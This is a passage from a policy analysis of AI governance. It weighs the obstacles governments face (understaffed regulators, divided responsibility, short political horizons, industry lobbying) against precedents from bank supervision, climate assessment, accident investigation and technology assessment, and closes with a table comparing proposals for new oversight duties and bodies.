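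Governments had little time to absorb the panel's first report. It came out in July, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva the following week, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The General Assembly designed the dialogue for exchanging views, and its resolution provides for the chairs to summarise the discussion. Governments do not negotiate rules there, so the meeting could bring out shared priorities but gave no state or company a new legal duty. A second dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

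Bodies that negotiate texts at the UN usually seek consensus, which gives reluctant countries a lot of influence. Chatham House warns that this can reduce an agreement to what the least willing government will accept, and says critics made the same complaint about the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. Even a unanimous text may change little. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter had since worked with the agency on tools for carrying it out. The others faced no consequences because the recommendation isn't binding.

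### Too few people and too little access

Shortages of staff and information block analysis as well as action. Chatham House reports that most regulators can't hire enough technical experts or run their own tests of the most advanced models. They rely on what developers report or voluntarily let them see. For example, no government inspector observed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the UN panel's account of it drew on disclosures from the two companies and an investigation by METR.

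Chatham House illustrates the gap between governments and AI companies by comparing their spending. It cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. When Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

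The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a public evaluator doesn't need a developer's budget. It needs the right to examine a finished model and enough people and computing power to test it. The EU's new enforcement powers include that right, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people just before those powers took effect.

Understaffing also weakens penalties. If the AI Office caught one breach in ten, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost an offending provider only 0.3% of turnover on average. Launching a month before a rival could easily be worth more than that. The Commission can also take a model off the market, which would hurt the provider far more, but such a drastic step requires evidence that would hold up in court, and the Office needs staff to gather it.

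### When responsibility is divided

Expert staff may still achieve little if one body sees the danger and another has the power to respond. Britain's banking system is a well-documented example. From 1997 the Bank of England was responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole, the Financial Services Authority for supervising individual banks, and the Treasury for the law. In early 2007 the Bank warned that banks were relying too heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets, but it had no power to order any bank to change. That August such borrowing became very difficult, and in September customers of Northern Rock queued to withdraw their savings.

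The following January, a parliamentary committee concluded that the three bodies had seemed to lack clear leadership. It also blamed the Financial Services Authority for supervising Northern Rock badly, so divided responsibility was only part of the cause. But the Bank's warning shows that a public body can analyse a structural risk well and still prompt almost no action.

Responsibility for AI is easy to divide in the same way. If a bank replaces its staff with AI agents from a dominant supplier, the bodies responsible for jobs, hacking and mergers all have an interest, but none is obviously in charge. Bales's interacting harms could grow in this kind of gap.

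Dividing responsibility for AI among separate bodies causes problems when a danger crosses their boundaries and nobody has a duty to follow it. Some division is harmless, however. Roberts and colleagues describe AI as a set of loosely connected problems, and see no need for the diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons to coordinate with the engineers who write standards for businesses. A single AI ministry could also lose the knowledge that health or transport regulators have built up over decades.

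### Short horizons

Politicians face voters every few years, but the benefits of preventing a structural risk might take much longer to appear. Even then, voters may not notice the benefits, because they can't see a disaster that didn't happen.

Natural disasters provide the best evidence. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with each county's votes in US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. A president who wanted votes therefore had a reason to neglect preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it saved about $15 of later damage.

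Voters might treat AI differently, but the events of 2026 look similar. The break-in at Hugging Face was sudden and easy to report. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks of the news. The gradual fall in hiring of young workers, by contrast, has led to research units and reports. Chatham House expects lasting international rules on AI to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing hurts politicians more than cooperating.

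Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that each visible crisis would pull money and analysts away from prevention, until institutions could no longer plan ahead and left their decisions to AI. In his simulation, human capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These timelines follow from the equations he chose, and he has no data from real institutions to check them against. His claim that crises draw analysts away from prevention is plausible and much easier to test. A researcher could count how many members of a ministry's foresight team move to emergency work each year, and how many return.

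Elections can also make governments act sooner, because politicians with short horizons favour issues that voters can see. By late 2026, AI was quite visible to voters. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington as the balance of power there was about to shift.

### Companies that lobby and supply

The companies a government might regulate also try to influence it. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. That total covers lobbying on all subjects, not just AI, and doesn't show whether the lobbying influenced policy.

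The White House shortened its planned review of powerful models from 90 days to 30 after companies complained. In Europe, France and Germany pressed for weaker rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act. Chatham House says they cited competitiveness and succeeded in weakening the rules. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young AI companies, had opposed strict rules. It is hard to say how much the companies persuaded the governments and how much the governments already wanted national champions. The final Act still imposed binding duties on providers of the most capable models.

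Roberts and colleagues write that some industry figures have used talk of an arms race to ask for both more public money and less regulation. They cite a 2020 article by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warning that Silicon Valley could lose to China. Such a warning increases the mistrust that makes agreement between countries difficult, even if it is sincere and correct.

A government may find it hard to punish a company it buys from. Britain's state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers for theft and false accounting, using evidence from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls in branch accounts. More than five years later, the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run the system because it had no replacement ready.

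An agency that has reorganised its work around a supplier's AI agents could get stuck with them, as happened with Horizon, which wasn't an AI system. Dependence on Horizon ruled out simply leaving it, but a public inquiry was still able to examine it in great detail. With AI, dependence could hinder the examination too, if the supplier employs the only people who understand the system and the contract lets it keep its test results secret.

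### When an obstacle is a safeguard

Skeptics of the more speculative claims about AI could welcome some of these obstacles. Governments can do real damage when they regulate a danger that never arrives, and making it hard for them to act quickly is one way to prevent this.

Antitrust law is the clearest obstacle. Companies have often used safety as an excuse to avoid competing. America's National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason not to let competition authorities trade off competition against safety. Most of those who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, though many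 wanted the authorities to publish guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Their suspicion is reasonable. If the four companies in the lawsuit agreed to release models more slowly, that could make the world safer, but it could also protect their prices and keep smaller rivals behind. An outsider couldn't easily tell which was happening. Another of the Chamber's experts concluded that governments should regulate AI in advance and leave antitrust law alone. That is a good answer to the companies, but it depends on a legislature being willing to regulate.

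Past alarms about AI give governments some reason to be cautious about new rules. OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei, who now wants to slow down, writes that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He was running a company that a pause would have affected. Still, if he is right, a government that had acted on those proposals would have given up a lot to gain time that nobody could have used well.

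Limits on the UN panel have a similar defence. If its scientists told governments what to do, governments that disagreed might trust them less and give their evidence less weight. Even short political horizons have a benefit, since elections let voters remove a government that has regulated badly.

This defence doesn't work for every obstacle. Antitrust law makes companies justify their agreements, and a limited mandate leaves decisions to governments that voters can remove. Both can stop a bad policy while letting a better one through. But a shortage of inspectors weakens sensible and foolish rules alike, and it also keeps the government from learning which rules are sensible. Dependence on a supplier and confusion over who is in charge cause the same problems.

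Removing obstacles to analysis is easier to justify than removing obstacles to action, because a government can hire evaluators and obtain developers' testing records without committing itself to regulating anything. If the records show that competition has no effect on testing, the sceptics will have a much stronger case than they have now.

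## Proposals for new duties and bodies, and their precedents

Developers' testing records are useful only if someone is responsible for studying them and someone else must respond to the findings. Most proposals for building structural analysis into government would create one of these duties. Governments have tried few of these proposals on AI, so the best evidence about how they would work comes from banking, climate science, transport safety and advice to legislatures.

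### From policy games to nuclear limits

Kilian has the broadest list of recommendations. One is to rehearse crises in policy games, as Britain has done for pandemics. In October 2016 officials spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, an imaginary influenza outbreak, and concluded that the country wasn't ready for a severe one. But the government didn't publish the report, and no minister had to tell the public how the government would fix the problems. It had carried out only some of the recommendations when Covid arrived in 2020.

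Kilian would also prohibit AI in areas such as nuclear command and early warning of attacks, where one failure could be catastrophic. No authority can impose this on nuclear-armed states, so he would begin by building international norms. Presidents Biden and Xi took a step toward one in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But their agreement has no inspections and doesn't mention early warning, so software could still give a president a false warning of incoming missiles. Even a complete ban wouldn't prevent the danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, because a navy could still use AI outside nuclear command to find enemy submarines.

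For AI development in general, Kilian prefers pauses for extra testing at set milestones to the complete halt that an open letter demanded in 2023. He admits that such policies are expensive and slow, and that officials may struggle to fund work that looks speculative. Milestones spread the cost over time and let governments adjust the rules as they learn. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research is a small voluntary version, but it binds only one company and so does little about the collective action problem.

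A government could turn Kilian's call to study indirect effects into a duty by requiring every national AI strategy to assess them. A 2001 EU directive created a similar duty for the environment. It requires governments to assess the environmental effects of certain plans, including secondary and cumulative effects, before adopting them. But the directive exempts plans that serve only national defence. A similar exemption for AI could exclude much of the AI race, which governments often justify on security grounds.

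Kilian also wants an international body that includes developers, policymakers and government leaders. He cites a 2023 proposal, which he co-wrote with Ross Gruetzemacher and others, for an international consortium to evaluate societal-scale risks from advanced AI. It would bring developers and outside evaluators together to coordinate tests and agree on how to respond to dangerous results. The proposal addresses a shortage of evaluators, poorly divided work, and incentives that discourage honest testing. Those incentives could persist within the consortium, because developers would help run the system that evaluates them. Governments have since set up a network of public AI institutes that compare testing methods, but the network has no power over companies.

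### How finance learned to watch the whole system

Before 2008, financial supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound. Suppose ten banks own the same kind of bond. One bank can make itself safer by selling some of its bonds to raise cash. But if all ten sell in the same week, the price collapses and every bank ends up weaker, although each acted prudently. A supervisor who looks at one bank at a time could easily miss this danger, which is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

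*European Systemic Risk Board* (Joyez, Massengo and colleagues, 2025) explains how the 2008 financial crisis changed supervision. In April 2009 the G20 countries promised to monitor the financial system as a whole. The United States created a council for this purpose in 2010, and the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which brings together central banks and the supervisors of banks, insurers and markets.

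The board works like this:

1. Every quarter, its staff and committees review the main risks to the financial system.
2. If a risk is significant, the board can issue a warning. The recipient doesn't have to reply.
3. If someone needs to act, the board can issue a recommendation, often with a deadline. The recipient must act or justify its inaction, a rule known as "act or explain".
4. The board grades the responses and publishes reports on compliance.

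The board decides by majority vote, so a country can't veto a warning about its own banks.

Most of the warnings have been about housing. Between 2016 and 2021 the board warned 18 countries about risks such as high household debt, and all of them tightened their rules, according to the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024). The board later judged that eight had done enough. It sent recommendations to eight of the other ten and planned to look again at the remaining two.

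France received its warning in 2019. Its financial stability council then limited mortgage repayments to 35% of a borrower's income and most loans to 25 years, and these limits became binding in January 2022. Joyez and colleagues, who work for the Banque de France, say the limits played a decisive role in preventing excessive risk-taking. The bank's governor sits on the council. They show that the limits followed the warning, but not what would have happened without the warning.

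Across the 24 recommendations that the ESRB had assessed, recipients complied in 61% of cases, largely complied in 16% and partly complied in 3%. In the remaining 20%, they took no action but gave an adequate explanation. The ESRB found only one recipient non-compliant. However, it gave these grades itself, and its first vice-chair co-wrote the review. The compliance rates also don't show whether a financial crisis became less likely.

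Pierre Schammo, a legal scholar at Durham University, offers a more independent view in *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision* (2019). He examines "inaction bias", the supposed tendency of supervisors to put off measures whose costs are immediate and whose benefits are distant and uncertain. Schammo thinks the usual account is too deterministic, because waiting is sometimes sensible and some supervisors care enough about stability to resist pressure. He writes that "act or explain" gives recommendations "some teeth".

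The European Central Bank can also tighten certain rules for banks when a national authority won't. Schammo doubts that this removes inaction bias, because an authority that fears anger at home still has the same reason to wait. Some authorities might prefer to let the central bank take the blame. The power doesn't cover several useful tools, such as limits on how much people can borrow relative to their income.

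The board's biggest practical weakness is slow access to data. It receives some detailed financial data automatically but has to justify each request for other data on individual institutions. The ESRB's review says that this left the board unable to analyse how risks at banks and insurers interacted during the market turmoil of March 2020 and March 2023.

The board's limited success depended on three conditions. A crisis had persuaded governments to create it, recipients of its recommendations had to act or explain why they hadn't, and many of those recipients already had binding powers. AI governance barely meets any of these conditions. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed governments but did far less damage than the 2008 crisis, and no AI body can make a government act or explain. Many warnings about AI would also have no suitable recipient. The French council could limit mortgages, but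 it is hard to name an authority that could stop all AI developers from shortening their tests.

### A similar system for AI developers

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley proposes to copy this approach. Mehta argues that current AI rules resemble bank supervision before 2008 because they focus on individual models. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards might work on similar systems at other companies before any of them can react. Mehta concentrates on models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and are subject to fewer rules.

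Companies, researchers and government testers would report dangerous findings to a public clearinghouse, which would pass them to expert groups with plans prepared in advance. A second part of the system would work like the capital that banks must hold against losses. Each model would get a score for how much harm it could do if it went wrong:

harm score = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with 10^26 training operations, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, the score is 4 × 10^25. If the company connects the model to twice as many systems, R rises to 1 and the score doubles. The company would then need stronger safeguards, such as an outside audit or a slower rollout.

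Mehta would also count the hours experts spend trying to break each model, giving more weight to hours from testers with better access. With his provisional weights, 1,000 hours of testing through an ordinary public interface would count as 200 hours with full access, before an adjustment for the testers' independence. Another score would measure whether the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta's system would tighten the requirements for all the leading companies when AI capabilities surge across the industry. This feature comes from a banking rule that makes banks hold more capital during a lending boom. It is the feature most relevant to the race between developers, because companies would lose less by being careful if their rivals had to be careful too.

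The harm score measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and widely used systems in the industry. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, A would stay the same for all of them, so the score could miss the kind of industry-wide change that the system is supposed to detect. Mehta partly makes up for this flaw by also tracking benchmark results and dangerous-capability tests.

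The larger obstacle is the lack of authority to make companies report. Mehta assigns the clearinghouse to two parts of the US Commerce Department, the export-control bureau and the AI testing centre now called CAISI, and acknowledges that neither has this power. The system would therefore start as a voluntary pilot, and a company that stayed out could avoid both the reporting and the extra safeguards.

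Financial supervisors can't fill this gap because the main AI developers are outside their reach, as Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the ESRB's scientific committee. The committee worries that many banks will rely on a few suppliers and on similar models that react to bad news in the same way. Supervisors could respond with stronger automatic trading halts or higher capital requirements, but these would protect banks from AI without affecting how developers test it.

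Even the EU's AI Office would need a broader mandate. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) compare EU laws with how finance and other fields understand systemic risk. They find the AI Act too narrow in tracing this risk to the capabilities of frontier models, and think the Digital Services Act does better. A board modelled on the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) would have to study connections between companies, including those whose models are not especially capable.

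### Lessons from the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for an international scientific body on AI. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Governments nominate many of its experts and approve its main summaries. In 2010, after the panel published an error about Himalayan glaciers, the world's science academies reviewed its process. They judged it successful overall but asked for better management and checking.

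AI assessments lack two advantages that the IPCC had: a history of earlier assessments and independent access to data. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, cites an argument that almost two decades of international climate assessments preceded the IPCC. It also reports that companies restrict access to the data that researchers need to study digital technologies. AI researchers have to ask developers for facts such as how long they tested a model, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide themselves.

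The UN's AI panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC, but it doesn't yet meet the data-access condition. One proposal in the institute's review is a panel on information technology with enough leverage to persuade companies to share key data. The UN's panel would benefit from the same leverage.

The IPCC is also a precedent for including social scientists on expert panels, as Jedlička recommends for AI. Economists and other social scientists help write its chapters on how societies can adapt to climate change and reduce emissions. The ESRB goes further by giving the chair and two vice-chairs of its scientific committee votes on its main board. The committee has 15 outside members, mostly academics. The UN's AI panel has only a few social scientists.

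However, good assessments don't solve collective action problems. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990, despite decades of IPCC reports. Emissions might have risen faster without the IPCC, but its record gives little reason to expect that an AI panel's reports would stop a race.

### What accident investigators can demand

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash, began in 1967 as part of the US Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department without fear of reprisal. It can enter accident sites and subpoena records, but can't order anyone to change anything. In another version of "act or explain", the transport secretary has 90 days to reply in writing to any recommendation the board makes to them, and must give reasons for any refusal.

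A danger can remain for decades despite a duty to reply. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began calling for technology that automatically stops trains before a crash. Congress required it on many lines only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020. The NTSB had the evidence and independence it needed, but the remedy did not become politically urgent until the California crash.

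The Institute for Law & AI's review mentions a proposal for a National Algorithms Safety Board in the United States. Such a board could investigate both which safeguard failed and why a company cut a test short. AI governance doesn't yet have the independence and access to data that this requires. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in was useful, but METR is a private organisation and can't subpoena anyone. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but it also enforces the rules, so it might have to investigate its own supervision. The NTSB was in a similar position before 1975. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. This begins to give the state access to data, but the agency that receives the reports isn't an independent investigator.

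The NTSB also offers a way to reduce the conflict of interest in Gruetzemacher's consortium. It lets aircraft makers and airlines help gather facts because they know their equipment best, but excludes them from its analysis and from writing the final report. An AI evaluator could similarly use a developer's engineers to set up a test but exclude them from interpreting the result.

### The office that Congress closed

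The Office of Technology Assessment is the closest precedent for a public body that studies a technology's wider effects. Congress created it in 1972 to get early warning of the benefits and harms of new technologies. It produced roughly 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it, and its reports set out policy options without choosing between them.

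Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics said that its studies took too long and that other bodies could do the work. The office cost only about $22 million a year, but it had few powerful defenders, and nobody had a duty to respond to its reports. Congress never repealed the law that created it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, began doing some technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019.

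The office had expertise and a careful balance between the parties, but it lacked secure funding. CAISSI has the same weakness, and an agency that politicians can easily redirect or underfund has reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The ESRB is harder to close because an EU regulation sets out its mission, so governments and the European Parliament would have to change the law.

### New rules for governments that use AI

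Some recent proposals concern public agencies that use AI themselves. Xavier recommends a framework with six parts:

1. Monitor what AI systems can do.
2. Sort each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how easily officials could reverse a mistake.
3. Set triggers in advance, so that certain incidents or new capabilities automatically lead to stricter controls.
4. Use several safeguards, in case one fails.
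5. Write an organisational plan that says who is responsible, how work will change and who can overrule the system.
6. Review everything on a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months.

The triggers are a response to the evidence dilemma. A benefits office might, for example, suspend an AI system if more than a fifth of appeals against its decisions succeed. But a rigid trigger could shut down a useful system because of a statistical fluke. Schammo describes an idea from the economist Charles Goodhart that would allow for such flukes. When a warning indicator crossed a set level, the authority would have to act or explain publicly why it needn't. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework.

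Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, judge public-sector rules by what an affected person can do. They ask who is affected, what harm officials track, where a person can complain and who can correct the decision. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and analysed 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina agencies must already keep track of their AI systems. Officials are also supposed to notify people whom AI may affect, but a person who receives no notice can't enforce this. The state's plans for AI-specific ways to challenge and correct decisions have owners and dates but are still advisory.

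Such protections can easily be removed. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements. Gaikwad and colleagues also cite a review that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record, but the figure is a good reason not to assume that a written duty has been carried out.

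A right to challenge decisions would have helped Dutch parents, but it does less to address structural harms. For example, a graduate who can't find a job because AI now does junior work has no particular decision to appeal.

### Duplication, delay and doing too little

The ESRB's history gives some support to the objection that new bodies duplicate old ones. The European Central Bank became the direct supervisor of the euro area's main banks in 2014 and now leads much of the EU's work on financial stability. Joyez and colleagues want the ESRB to avoid repeating that work. The ESRB's review identified 47 places where other EU laws give it extra tasks, and raised doubts about whether all of them were necessary. Few people seem to read the ESRB's regular publications. Its quarterly risk dashboard got 316 recorded views, compared with 7,077 for the central bank's main stability report, though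 these figures exclude visitors who refused cookies.

The best reply is that a government can create a new duty without creating a large new agency. The ESRB consists mainly of existing authorities, and the European Central Bank supports its secretariat. The ESRB adds to those authorities' work by covering the whole EU and monitoring investment funds and insurers as well as banks. An AI version could be a committee of existing regulators with a small staff, a legal right to the regulators' data and the power to demand a reply from each of them. The Dutch department that coordinates algorithm oversight already does part of this job.

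New bodies could also slow useful technology. A false alarm about AI could delay a medical tool or push a small company out of business, and the people harmed may never find out. Schammo's point that waiting can be sensible applies here. But the risk of delay depends on a body's powers. A panel that publishes warnings delays nobody, a duty to explain takes officials some time, and a mandatory pause can delay a developer by months. Governments can start with the weaker powers and add stronger ones if evidence of harm accumulates.

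Others worry that bodies of this kind would do too little. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that monitoring can't replace prevention. In the model, monitoring and later intervention don't change the chance that an irreversible disaster eventually happens, which depends only on the underlying rate of such disasters. Each institution in the model also invests too little in prevention because some of the benefit goes to others.

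The conclusion about monitoring follows from the assumption that later intervention can't affect the disaster. In practice, monitoring can lead to prevention, as when a warning about household debt leads a government to limit mortgages. But the model still shows the main risk in copying the ESRB, which is that governments create a body to watch the AI race without giving anyone the power to change it.

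### Proposals and precedents compared

| Proposal | Owner | Obstacle it addresses | Closest precedent | Uptake so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight and policy games | Ministries | Evidence that arrives late | Office of Technology Assessment, Exercise Cygnus | Some analysis, and a US duty to study scenarios for jobs |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Nuclear-armed states | Distrust between states | The 2024 US–China statement | A political promise without inspections |
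| Pauses at set milestones | Legislatures | Competition between developers | Bank capital rules that tighten in a boom | Limited voluntary action by one company |
| International evaluation consortium | Developers and outside evaluators | Too few evaluators, with poor incentives | NTSB rules on manufacturers' role | Public institutes compare methods, with no power over companies |
| Social scientists on expert panels | The UN and national governments | Little expertise on institutions and rivalry | IPCC, ESRB scientific committee | Partial action on the UN panel |
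| Assessment of indirect effects in AI strategies | Ministries that write the strategies | Fear of falling behind | EU environmental assessment of plans | No general duty |
| Industry-wide monitoring and safety buffers | US Commerce Department, with counterparts elsewhere | Nobody watches all developers together | ESRB | Proposal only |
| Independent AI accident board | Legislatures | Investigators lack legal access to evidence | NTSB | Proposal only, though some laws require incident reports |
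| Automatic triggers and organisational plans | Public agencies | Uncertainty about when to act | Warning indicators in bank supervision | Untested proposal |
| Rights to notice, challenge and correction | Legislatures | Duties that affected people can't enforce | US federal memorandum of 2024 | Agency duties in North Carolina, but the AI-specific rights are advisory |
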